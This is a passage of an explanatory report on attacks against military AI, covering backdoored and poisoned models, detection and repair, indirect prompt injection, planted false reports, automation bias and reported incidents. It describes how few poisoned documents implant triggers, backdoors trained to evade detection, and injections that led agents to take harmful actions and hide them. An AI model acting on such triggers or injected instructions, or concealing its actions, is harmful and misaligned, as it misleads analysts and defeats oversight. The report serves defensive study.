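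## Experiments on corrupted training data, hidden backdoors and language-model assistants

An attacker who can change a model's training data can create a weakness and choose what triggers it, whereas a printed pattern relies on a weakness the model already has.

### How a model learns a backdoor

Suppose a model decides whether a vehicle is a tank by adding up evidence from its shape, s, and from a painted marking, t, which is 1 if the marking is there and 0 if it isn't:

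score = s + v · t

A positive score means "tank" and a negative score means "lorry". The marking never appears in the original training photographs, so t is 0 in all of them and the weight v has no effect on the loss. The attacker adds a few photographs of marked tanks, for which t is 1, and labels them "lorry". Only the scores of these added photographs depend on v, so training lowers v until the model classifies them as lorries. If an ordinary tank scores 4 and v ends up at −8, a marked tank scores 4 − 8 = −4.

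An ordinary test uses photographs without the marking, so the model again multiplies v by zero and does exactly as well as a clean model, however many photographs the tester uses. In a deep network, no single weight represents the marking, but the principle is much the same.

Triggers can be more selective than this. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch that made a model misread one type of traffic sign. The training data also included correctly labelled images of other signs with the patch, so the model learned to ignore it there. Someone who photographed the patch on another type of sign would notice nothing unusual. Other triggers worked only in one position or one colour, or consisted of a colour filter over the whole picture. In one example, a patch made an object detector miss the zebra that carried it but still find the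 rest of the herd.

### TrojAI's sequestered models

These triggers come from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started in 2020 to find backdoors in finished models. IARPA assumed that a buyer receives a model from a supplier and cannot inspect the training data. The test teams built 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. The models included image classifiers, object detectors, malware detectors and language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

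In each round, NIST published some models, labelled to show which had backdoors, and withheld others. It ran research teams' detection software on its own isolated machines. Teams could resubmit about every 12 hours and might gradually have tuned their software to the withheld models, so NIST kept a further set to check for this. These precautions make the results more trustworthy than most in this field, where researchers usually test their own defences.

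The main measure was the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

### Two ways to look for a backdoor

Weight analysis looks for traces of a backdoor in a model's weights, without running the model. Software calculates statistics for each layer, such as the mean, the spread and the singular values, which describe how strongly the layer amplifies different patterns. A classifier then learns from labelled examples which statistics separate backdoored models from clean ones. For example, a team at the University of California, San Diego, reasoned that if a trigger can make the model label any picture a "speed limit sign", the last layer has to respond to very varied evidence for that label, so the weights leading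 to it tend to add up to an unusually large number.

Weight analysis is fast. One team's software checked a round of malware detectors for backdoors in about ten minutes. But the method needs many example models labelled as clean or backdoored, so an air force buying one tank detector would first have to train many versions of both kinds. It also worked less well on larger models, which have more spare weights for a backdoor to spread across.

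Trigger inversion runs the model and works backwards to the trigger. The software picks a label that an attacker might want, such as "lorry", and lays a patch over clean pictures x. The mask m is 1 where the patch covers the picture and 0 elsewhere, and p is the pattern on the patch. The software adjusts both to turn the pictures into lorries while keeping the patch small:

minimise the average of L((1 − m) · x + m · p, lorry) + λ · size(m)

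Here L is the loss for the label "lorry", and λ sets the weight given to patch size. The software repeats this for every label. If most labels need a patch covering a third of the picture but "lorry" needs one covering only 2 percent, the model probably has a backdoor.

Existing programs needed an average of 50 hours to scan one object detector for hidden backdoors, but TrojAI allowed ten minutes. A team led by Purdue University cut the scanning time to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most suspicious pairs of labels and parts of the picture.

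These are the highest AUCs that Reese and colleagues list for the two methods in the same rounds.

| Task and round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Text, three tasks (January 2022) | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Image classification (September 2022) | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection (February 2023) | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents (July 2023) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detection (November 2023) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
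| Hostile network traffic (February 2024) | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The trigger-inversion score for game-playing agents comes from a related method that measures how strongly each input affects the agent's decisions but does not reconstruct a trigger.

Object detection is the closest of these tasks to finding vehicles in drone video. In an earlier round, with two architectures and one dataset, weight analysis and trigger inversion both reached 0.96. When the models became more varied, weight analysis dropped to 0.75, while trigger inversion dropped only to 0.93.

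For language models, Purdue's team searched for the attacker's planned response instead of the trigger. A model that has memorised a fixed response will usually complete it with great confidence once given the first word, so the software tries every possible first word and checks for this confidence. It scored a perfect 1.00 in TrojAI's first language-model round, but that round had only 12 test models. If six of them were clean, software that wrongly flags 30 percent of clean models would have had a 12 percent chance of flagging none of them (0.7⁶). The method also averaged 0.98 on 125 models, but the team had made most of those. The method depends on a fixed response, whereas in later TrojAI models the trigger led to a newly written advertisement that suited the user's question. Despite the perfect score, Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem.

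### Weaknesses that nobody planted

Both methods can flag a model that nobody has attacked. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit this "natural" trojan much like a planted one. NIST tried to limit false alarms by training accurate models that resisted evasion, but they remained a major problem throughout the programme. A contractor's model may have been trained less carefully, so the same software could raise more false alarms on it.

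Purdue's team developed a check for natural triggers. It compares the internal features that a patch adds with the features that normally distinguish the two classes. If they largely match, the patch probably reproduces a real difference between the classes, such as the shape of a turret. The check improved the accuracy of three existing programs by between 2 and 41 percent. Telling natural triggers from planted ones matters when deciding whether to accuse the supplier of sabotage, but less when deciding whether to fly the drone, since an enemy can use either to hide a tank.

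Detection software also transferred poorly. When NIST ran the entries from each of three image-classification rounds on the other rounds' models, several that had done well in their own round did badly in the others, although the task was the same. The teams needed substantial new work to move from images to language. One team's entries did transfer better with each round. Still, an AUC from one of these rounds is a weak guide to how the software would do on a new infrared tank detector.

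### Why most alarms would be false

About half of TrojAI's models had backdoors. The share among models that armed forces buy is unknown but presumably much lower, so a larger proportion of alarms would be false. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean ones. If a buyer uses it on 10,000 models, of which 1 percent are backdoored, it will flag 90 backdoored models and 990 clean ones.

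| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms, or about 8 percent, are correct. If half the models were backdoored, 90 percent of the alarms would be correct. If the suspicion scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, the detector's error rates correspond to an AUC of about 0.965, which is better than seven of the twelve TrojAI scores above.

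The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10 percent to 0.9 percent for half the alarms to be correct. To be 95 percent confident of a rate that low, a tester would need to run the detector on about 330 clean models without a false alarm. TrojAI's largest hidden test set had 504 models, presumably about half of them clean.

A second test with the same error rates would raise the share of correct alarms to 45 percent, but only if the two tests' errors were independent. A natural weakness would probably set off both tests. Running trigger inversion on any model that weight analysis flags is a more useful second step, because inversion produces a candidate trigger that the buyer can print and try out.

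One percent may also be too low for a particular contract, because a state that wants to sabotage tank-detection systems will target the firms that make them. If the buyer has reason to think the chance of sabotage is 20 percent, an alarm from the same detector is right 69 percent of the time.

The detector is better at clearing models. Only 10 of the 8,920 it clears have backdoors, about one in 900. But this assumes the attacker hasn't prepared for the test. One of TrojAI's teams developed GRASP, a way of training backdoors that makes them harder to find by trigger inversion.

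### Removing a backdoor

Throwing away a suspect model is expensive, so TrojAI also tested repairs. Each repair's score was the share of the attack's success it removed multiplied by the share of the model's accuracy it kept. A repair that cuts the attack's success rate from 100 to 10 percent and keeps 95 percent of the accuracy scores 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

One repair method for image classifiers corrects the model's internal signals while the model runs. It was trained on 144 backdoored sign classifiers. It scored above 0.9, and the trigger still worked about 7 percent of the time. Language models were much harder to repair. In results from late 2024, the best entry scored 0.52, and the attacks still succeeded 66 percent of the time on average. Another team reduced this to 41 percent, but its repaired models scored 25 percent on a general-knowledge test with four options per question,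 which is no better than guessing.

Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor completely and be certain it is gone. Partial removal still helps, because an enemy could hardly rely on a trigger that works 7 percent of the time. But the owner can measure that rate only with the real trigger, which they may never have found.

### How few documents it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share, such as 0.1 percent, which made poisoning look impractical because language models learn from so much text. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, Anthropic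 and other institutions, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random words and word fragments.

At every model size, 250 such documents were enough to implant a backdoor, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model. Reaching 0.1 percent would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length. The tank example suggests why so few documents were enough. Clean text does not contain the trigger, so adding more of it does little to correct what the model has learned about the trigger.

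The backdoor in these runs only made the model write gibberish. An enemy who got the trigger phrase into a captured document could stop an assistant from summarising it, but the analyst would see at once that something was wrong. A backdoor that made the assistant leave one military unit out of a summary would be far more dangerous, and the experiment does not show that 250 documents could implant one.

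Smaller experiments tested other behaviour. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo so that the trigger made them answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the researchers increased the clean data for Llama from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Fine-tuning is probably the greater concern for a military model, because the data often comes from outside contractors, whom an enemy might infiltrate.

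The study did not test whether the backdoors survive the safety training that a commercial model gets before release, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch. However, Reese and colleagues describe one study in which three of four kinds of poisoning survived safety training, and another in which training against attacks sometimes taught a model to hide its backdoor better. Putting a backdoor into a model of this size therefore takes few resources, but it is uncertain how often the backdoor would still work when the model is delivered.

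### Instructions in retrieved documents

An attacker who cannot tamper with a model's training data may still be able to plant text in the documents it retrieves. When an analyst asks a question, a typical assistant searches a document store for similar passages, copies them into the prompt and writes an answer from them. For prompt injection to work, the planted text has to get into the store, come up in the search and then change the model's answer as the attacker intended. The attacker can make the text more likely to come up by writing about something analysts are bound to ask about, such as a particular air-defence unit.

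Researchers have mostly measured the last step of an attack, in which the model acts on the attacker's instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt counted as successful only if the model took a harmful action and concealed it. Attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 to 8.5 percent. The attackers could see the whole conversation, which a foreign intelligence service normally could not.

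Even a 0.5 percent success rate is a serious risk, because it is easy to plant text in many documents. If each of 200 documents has an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 63 percent. Injections that succeeded against the most resistant models also worked on others 44 to 81 percent of the time, so an attack tested on the public version of one of the Pentagon's assistants may well work on the military version.

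*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found much higher rates in tasks taken from legal work. Injections succeeded 66 percent of the time against GPT-5.2, 58 percent against GPT-5.4 and 56 percent against Gemini 3 Pro, but only 9.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the individual figures matter less than the sevenfold difference between models on sale at about the same time. One open model had a lower rate than the GPT models because it could not take in enough text and missed some of the injections, so a low rate is not always a sign of resistance.

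Two of the attacks on legal work closely resemble changes an enemy might want to make to an intelligence summary. Inserting a damaging admission into a court filing worked up to 88 percent of the time, and making the agent leave out a documented conflict of interest worked almost as often. A reader who has not seen the sources would have trouble noticing either change.

The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, and even results from a single test can mislead. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a test by the security company Gray Swan that replays 85 recorded agent sessions up to the point where an outsider could have inserted text. An attack program called Shade then writes the injection. The report warns against reading too much into comparisons between models, because Gray Swan trained Shade against Claude models and because a model may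 behave oddly when it takes over another model's session. None of the three tests used military documents.

Limiting what an agent can do is more dependable than relying on the model to refuse. An assistant that can read files but not send or change them cannot leak them, though it can still write a false summary.

### False reports without instructions

An enemy can also plant false reports that contain no instructions in the sources an assistant summarises. Resistance to prompt injection does not help, because an assistant that summarises these sources correctly will still repeat the falsehoods.

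Repetition makes this worse. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an enemy brigade is at a river crossing, and that a report placing it there is four times as likely if the brigade is there as if it isn't. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 4³, from 1:9 to 64:9, a probability of 88 percent. If all three reports copy one social-media post, the odds rise only to 4:9, or 31 percent. If the enemy would have written the post wherever the brigade was, the probability should stay at 10 percent.

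Software that records the source of each report can avoid counting one post three times. Working out that the enemy wrote the post is ordinary intelligence work, but it is harder if the analyst sees only the summary.

### Whether people catch a wrong recommendation

The last safeguard is the person who checks the AI's output, but that person can be subject to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for this bias in 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, and those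 who knew a little trusted it too much. The bias levelled off among people who knew more. A short introductory course might therefore make some users worse at checking.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9 percent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent. Those percentages appear to be based on all trials, including those in which the AI was right. When only trials with wrong advice are counted, and differences between the groups are adjusted for, the rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians.

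The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this figure is harder to interpret. The advice was correct in about half of the trials, so the figure would mean that people rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes trials in which the AI agreed with a participant's first answer and the participant kept it, which is not a rejection.

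The cadets' results are encouraging, but real reviewing is harder in several ways. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas a Maven user may see the yellow box first. The AI's advice was wrong about half the time, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more of these errors when a system is nearly always right. The cadets switched answers almost twice as often when they were told the AI had been extensively tested as when they were told testing was still under way. An attacker who manipulates a well-tested system may therefore face less careful reviewers.

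A small error rate also adds up at Maven's pace. If an enemy falsified 1 percent of 1,000 recommendations an hour and reviewers accepted 8 percent of the false ones, they would accept a false recommendation about every 75 minutes.

In both experiments, the AI made a recommendation every time participants could change their answer, so neither experiment covered missed targets, which are the errors reviewers are least likely to catch.

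## What has been observed in war and in flight

Reports from recent wars describe serious mistakes by people using AI, but no well-documented case of an enemy deliberately manipulating a learned model in combat or in flight. The events below fall into four classes: manipulation of a learned model, older deception or jamming that also affects AI, theft, and plain error. Each class needs a different remedy. For example, correcting a database prevents some errors but doesn't protect against decoys.

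| Event | Class | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys and camouflage in Ukraine | Older deception | Good that they exist, weak on how they affect AI |
| Tyres on the wings of Russian bombers | Older deception, possibly manipulation | One US official's remark; purpose disputed |
| Jamming of drones | Older jamming | Good that it happens, weak on how much AI helps |
| AI drones captured in Ukraine | Theft of equipment | Good for the parts, none for the weights |
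| US strike on a school in Minab, Iran | Plain error | Leaks from an unpublished inquiry |
| Near-boarding of a Chinese ship | Plain error | One news report with four anonymous sources |
| False satellite positions in airliners | Older deception, no AI involved | Strong, from flight data |
| Mass querying of commercial language models | Alleged theft | Mostly the accusing companies' own records |

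### Decoys, tyres and camouflage

In 2022 the Washington Post reported that Ukraine's wooden copies of American HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. The count came from Ukrainian officials, who had reason to exaggerate it. The decoys fooled people watching drone video. They would probably also fool an AI detector, because it is trained on images that people have labelled.

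In 2023, satellite images showed car tyres covering the wings of Russian bombers, a tactic that somewhat resembles the evasion attacks researchers study. A NATO official told CNN that the tyres were probably meant to protect the aircraft from drones. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings made it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise an aircraft. Moore gave no measurements, and if the Russians only wanted a cheap shield, any effect on AI was a side effect. Tyres could also confuse some missile seekers that contain no learned model and instead compare the view ahead with a stored picture.

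In June 2025 Ukrainian drones hit several of these bombers on their airfields, and footage from the Ukrainian security service showed tyres on some of the aircraft. The service said that AI had helped drones that lost their signal, but human operators also controlled the drones, so the raid does not show whether tyres prevent a model from recognising an aircraft.

Ordinary camouflage may be a bigger obstacle to AI than any of this. In Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, says that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. The article puts Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60 percent. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven was about as accurate at identifying tanks, while soldiers identified them correctly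 84 percent of the time, and that Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in snow.

An attack would be hard to notice with a baseline this low. Suppose a detector normally finds 60 percent of vehicles and an enemy's new paint cuts this to 50 percent. The detector's owner would need to know the true positions of nearly 200 vehicles to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop at the usual 95 percent confidence level, and in war the owner rarely knows where the missed vehicles are.

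### Drones that keep flying when jammed

Most small attack drones in Ukraine need a radio link to a pilot, and jamming often cuts that link in the last few hundred metres of the approach, when the drone is low and close to the enemy's transmitters. With AI guidance, the pilot marks a target while the link still works. The drone's computer then tracks that patch of the camera image and steers towards it without further input from the pilot.

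Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. A hit would then take one or two drones instead of five to ten. The estimate is not from a controlled trial, and developers have an interest in high figures. It doesn't contradict Matviyuk, because the drones Bondar describes follow a target that a person has already found, while he is talking about software that has to find targets itself.

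Jamming disrupts a drone's radio link but does not affect its AI model. The drone then relies more on the model, because the pilot can't correct it if it starts following the wrong object. Both sides also avoid jamming by using drones that are controlled through a trailing optical fibre and need no AI.

### What captured drones have revealed

In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described the V2U, a Russian attack drone that it said could search for and select targets by itself. The captured drone had a Chinese-made minicomputer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin module. Horvath and colleagues measured electromagnetic emissions from several boards, including one from the same family. Ukraine can therefore buy similar hardware to practise on. The service also said the drone navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored pictures of the ground.

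The published findings cover parts and functions, but not the model's weights. The omission is only weak evidence that Ukraine failed to extract the weights, because announcing success would prompt Russia to retrain the model.

An older precedent for copying a captured drone is the American RQ-170 surveillance drone that Iran obtained in 2011. Iran later displayed aircraft with much the same shape, but this is weak evidence that it got anything useful from the computers inside, because copying a drone's shape is a different problem from copying its software.

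### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, at least one Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials said at least 168 people were killed, over 100 of them under 12, according to Military Times. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside the base's perimeter. A wall had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016, and the school had its own website.

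US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, and used Maven to generate and rank targets. More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether Maven had picked the school, but the leaked findings of the Pentagon's inquiry point to an older failure. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which relies largely on Bloomberg, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that also describes a missed note and unconnected systems. Both accounts may come from the same officials.

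People disagree about how much the AI was to blame. Former military officials told Semafor in March that humans were at fault, and Matviyuk, who had no inside knowledge, thought the missile had simply flown to the coordinates it was given. According to later leaks reported in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir answered that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting its deficiencies, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true if Maven worked as designed but its users expected a check that it did not perform. Since the strike, Palantir has reportedly built tools to look for inconsistencies in the intelligence.

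The officials also blamed cuts in civilian-protection staff and the order for an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to check targets. More time might have saved the school, since a person looking at recent satellite images could have seen the playground.

This was a plain error, and nobody has produced evidence that Iran tampered with the record. But a false entry in a trusted database has the same effect whoever put it there. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* predicts that enemies will attack the data that military AI depends on, partly with synthetic images and forged documents. An enemy could also cause another Minab without adding anything false, by stopping one correction from reaching the right database.

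### The Chinese ship

Another error nearly caused a confrontation with China, as CNN first reported on 18 September 2026 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Four people familiar with the episode told CNN that an intelligence report circulated that spring, during the Iran war, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to intercept the ship, and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and called off the operation.

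The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* gives the fullest retelling of how the mistake happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot classified signals intelligence and open-source information, including details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst used AI again to turn that answer into a formal report, which went out across the military. CNN could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

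The second use of AI probably did as much damage as the first. A chatbot's guess about a manifest looks like a guess, but once it is in the standard format of an intelligence report, readers have little reason to suspect that it came from a chatbot. People stopped the operation by going back to the underlying intelligence.

Many outlets have since carried the story, but they all repeat CNN, so they count as one report. Some details have also changed in the retelling. NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* notes that CNN did not say where the ship was going, but Homeland Security Newswire, which does not name CNN, says the ship was carrying the components to Iran.

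CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii that supplied the intelligence replied to its questions. The account is detailed and plausible, but no document has confirmed it. One source told CNN that similar AI errors had been found elsewhere in the intelligence community, but did not say how many.

The episode counts as an error because nobody has suggested that China planted anything. But a hostile shipper could write a misleading manifest or hide instructions in one, and an analyst who works this way would give it to the chatbot.

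### False positions in the cockpit

A satellite-navigation receiver works out its position from the time that signals take to arrive from several satellites:

distance = speed of light × travel time

An error of one microsecond in one signal's travel time changes the calculated distance to that satellite by 300 metres. The signals are very faint by the time they reach an aircraft, so a transmitter on the ground can jam them by drowning them out. It can also spoof them by sending imitation signals with altered timing, which cause the receiver to calculate a false position. If all the timings shift by the same amount, the position stays roughly right but the receiver's clock goes wrong.

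The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, reported that events in which aircraft lost the satellite signal rose by 220 percent between 2021 and 2024. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and flight planners, found that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and 1,500 a day by August. Sweden's transport agency received 733 reports of interference in 2025 up to late August, compared with 55 in all of 2023. Some of these counts come from recorded flight data and others from pilots who chose to report, so they measure different things, but they all rise steeply. They predate the war with Iran, so they may understate interference in the Gulf in 2026.

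Much of this interference is aimed at drones and missiles, but it also affects airliners that fly through it. The terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground, so a false position can trigger a "pull up" warning over flat country. After enough false alarms, crews may ignore the system or switch it off, losing its protection against real terrain. The aircraft also broadcasts the false position to air-traffic control and other aircraft. Inertial sensors track movement without outside signals, but some installations use satellite positions to correct their drift. Spoofing can therefore corrupt this backup too, and the error may remain after the aircraft has left the area. In September 2023 OPSGROUP described a business jet that nearly entered Iranian airspace without clearance after false signals affected its navigation.

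The receiver and the warning system follow rules that engineers wrote, and they calculate correctly from false input, so none of these events are attacks on AI models. They show how an error spreads when several systems share one source. A learned model that used satellite positions would have the same weakness. A landing aid that works from camera images would not, so it could help pilots notice spoofing.

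Individual cases can be less certain than the totals. On 1 September 2025 the European Commission said that jamming had disrupted satellite navigation on a flight carrying its president to Plovdiv, Bulgaria, the day before. The tracking service Flightradar24 replied that the aircraft had reported good signal quality from take-off to landing. Outsiders could check the signal quality because airliners, unlike military drones, broadcast their data openly.

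### Mass copying of commercial models

The largest reported thefts of AI models were carried out through user accounts, not captured equipment. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. According to Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them. Anthropic attributed about 150,000, less than 1 percent of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

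The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic also described a network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed these queries with unrelated customer traffic. Diluting an attack this way defeated the pooled monitor in Schwarzer and colleagues' experiment. Anthropic says it identified the companies partly from internet addresses and other technical traces, so a provider can sometimes detect copying even when the content of the queries doesn't reveal it.

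Similar accusations go back further. In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's interface, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek has denied part of this. It told reviewers of its 2025 Nature paper that its R1 model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though its web training data would have included some AI-generated text. That reply predates Anthropic's accusation and does not address it.

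The evidence for the campaigns comes mainly from companies that compete with the accused and would gain from restrictions on them. Outsiders cannot inspect the accusing companies' logs. Still, Chinese publications support the general claim. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes papers from 2024 to 2026 on distilling leading models, including some on avoiding detection. Researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army, the defence industry and the Chinese Academy of Sciences did much of that work.

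The US government has so far dealt with copying mostly indirectly. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memorandum calling the companies' interfaces an "unprotected pipeline" for American intellectual property. An executive order set up a voluntary arrangement that gives federal agencies access to some new models up to 30 days before release. Congress has been advancing a bill on chip-making technology, which would limit the hardware Chinese firms can use but not their queries to the companies' models. Just Security proposes using existing legal powers against the copiers in escalating phases.

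### Does a copied language model help an army?

Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that distillation erodes America's military advantage even if nobody breaches a military network. Elbaum, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, reasons that the Pentagon's most advanced systems depend on commercial frontier models (the most capable ones available). Anyone with a subscription can collect these models' answers and train their own models on them, so rivals catch up before the Pentagon has finished building on the originals. He wants Pentagon staff placed inside the AI companies, a period of exclusive military use before each release, payments to the companies for the delay, and faster adaptation of models with fresh military data.

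Part of Elbaum's evidence is a ranking based on people's comparisons of chatbots' answers, in which the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent. China has only 15 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity, compared with roughly three-quarters for the United States, so he infers that distillation explains much of the narrowing. This argument relies on ruling out other explanations, so it is weaker if he has missed any. Elbaum acknowledges that other factors contribute and that measuring distillation's share would be complex. The ranking also doesn't measure how well a model plans an air raid.

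Elbaum's example of cheap copying also understates the cost. He cites a 2023 Stanford project that spent $600 on a model with abilities similar to Meta's Llama, which had cost $82,000 to train. But the Stanford team started from the finished Llama and trained it further on answers from an OpenAI model, so the $600 paid only for the last step. Starting from nothing would have cost the $82,000 as well.

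The query counts also suggest that the copier still has to do nearly all of the basic training. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would supply 32 billion tokens, about 0.3 percent of a 10-trillion-token training set. Copying saves work later, when developers train a model to reason by giving it hard problems and rewarding correct solutions. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains that each round of this training makes the next more productive, and that a copier can skip much of this process by starting from another model's solutions.

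A copied general model is still far from a military system. It lacks the intelligence feeds, target databases and trained staff that make Maven useful, as well as the separate detectors that find vehicles in overhead images, which are trained on images that can't be obtained from a chatbot. Elbaum concedes that frontier models are necessary but not sufficient, and his remedy weakens the claim in his title. If fresh battlefield data will set the Pentagon's systems apart, an opponent who copies the commercial model still lacks the most important part.

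A good copy of a general model is close to a finished tool for work the model can do almost unaided, such as writing software, summarising documents and breaking into computers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the leading AI companies' industry body, warns that copiers can reproduce a model's abilities without its safety measures. The lack of safety measures is an advantage for an army that wants help with hacking. The Jamestown Foundation reports existing and proposed Chinese military uses of distilled models, but a published proposal does not show that a system works.

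Elbaum's exclusive period would help less than faster adoption. The lead in systems that are actually in service is roughly

lead = exclusive period + copying time + rival's integration time − own integration time

If the Pentagon has one month of exclusive use, a rival takes three months to copy the model, and each side takes six months to build it into its systems, the Pentagon's lead is 1 + 3 + 6 − 6 = 4 months. If the rival needs only two months for integration, the lead disappears. Without the month of exclusive use, the Pentagon would then be a month behind.

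### What secrecy hides

An armed force that discovers a successful attack on its AI has reason to hide it, because an announcement would tell the enemy that the method works. The attacker also keeps quiet so that the defender will not repair the weakness, and some victims never find out they were attacked. Failed attacks stay hidden too, because a defender who publicises one may reveal how it was detected, and an attacker gains nothing by admitting one.

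Suppose each successful attack has a 5 percent chance of becoming public. Ten attacks would then all stay secret about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰). If someone initially thought ten attacks were as likely as none, the lack of public cases should lower their probability of ten only from 50 to about 37 percent. A hundred attacks would all stay secret less than 1 percent of the time. The lack of public cases is therefore better evidence against many attacks than against a few. But the 5 percent is invented, and the calculation assumes that whether one attack becomes public doesn't affect the others, while a government that hides one may well hide all of them.

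The incidents that become public are a skewed sample. The Minab strike could not stay secret because it killed children at a site that anyone can examine in satellite images. But *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026), relaying Bloomberg, reports that Pete Hegseth's advisers told staff the Pentagon's report, nearly finished for months, would stay unpublished until after the midterm elections of 3 November at the earliest. The ship incident became public because four people talked. If an AI error sent a patrol to an empty field, it would probably not be reported in a newspaper or examined by an inquiry.

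Successes are just as hard to count. The Pentagon and its suppliers publish how fast Maven works and how many people use it, but not how many of its recommendations in Iran were correct. At least one of the more than 1,000 targets on the first day was a disastrous error, and nobody outside the Pentagon can say how many other errors there were.

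## What military red teams, test offices and auditors have found

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a measurement of how often deception works against any battlefield AI system. Testers in an official trial can measure this because, unlike in a war, they know where every vehicle was and which runs included an attack. The public evidence consists of a detailed plan for trials, reports of a few accidents, and audits that reviewed offices and records but did not attack any model.

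### What an operational test adds

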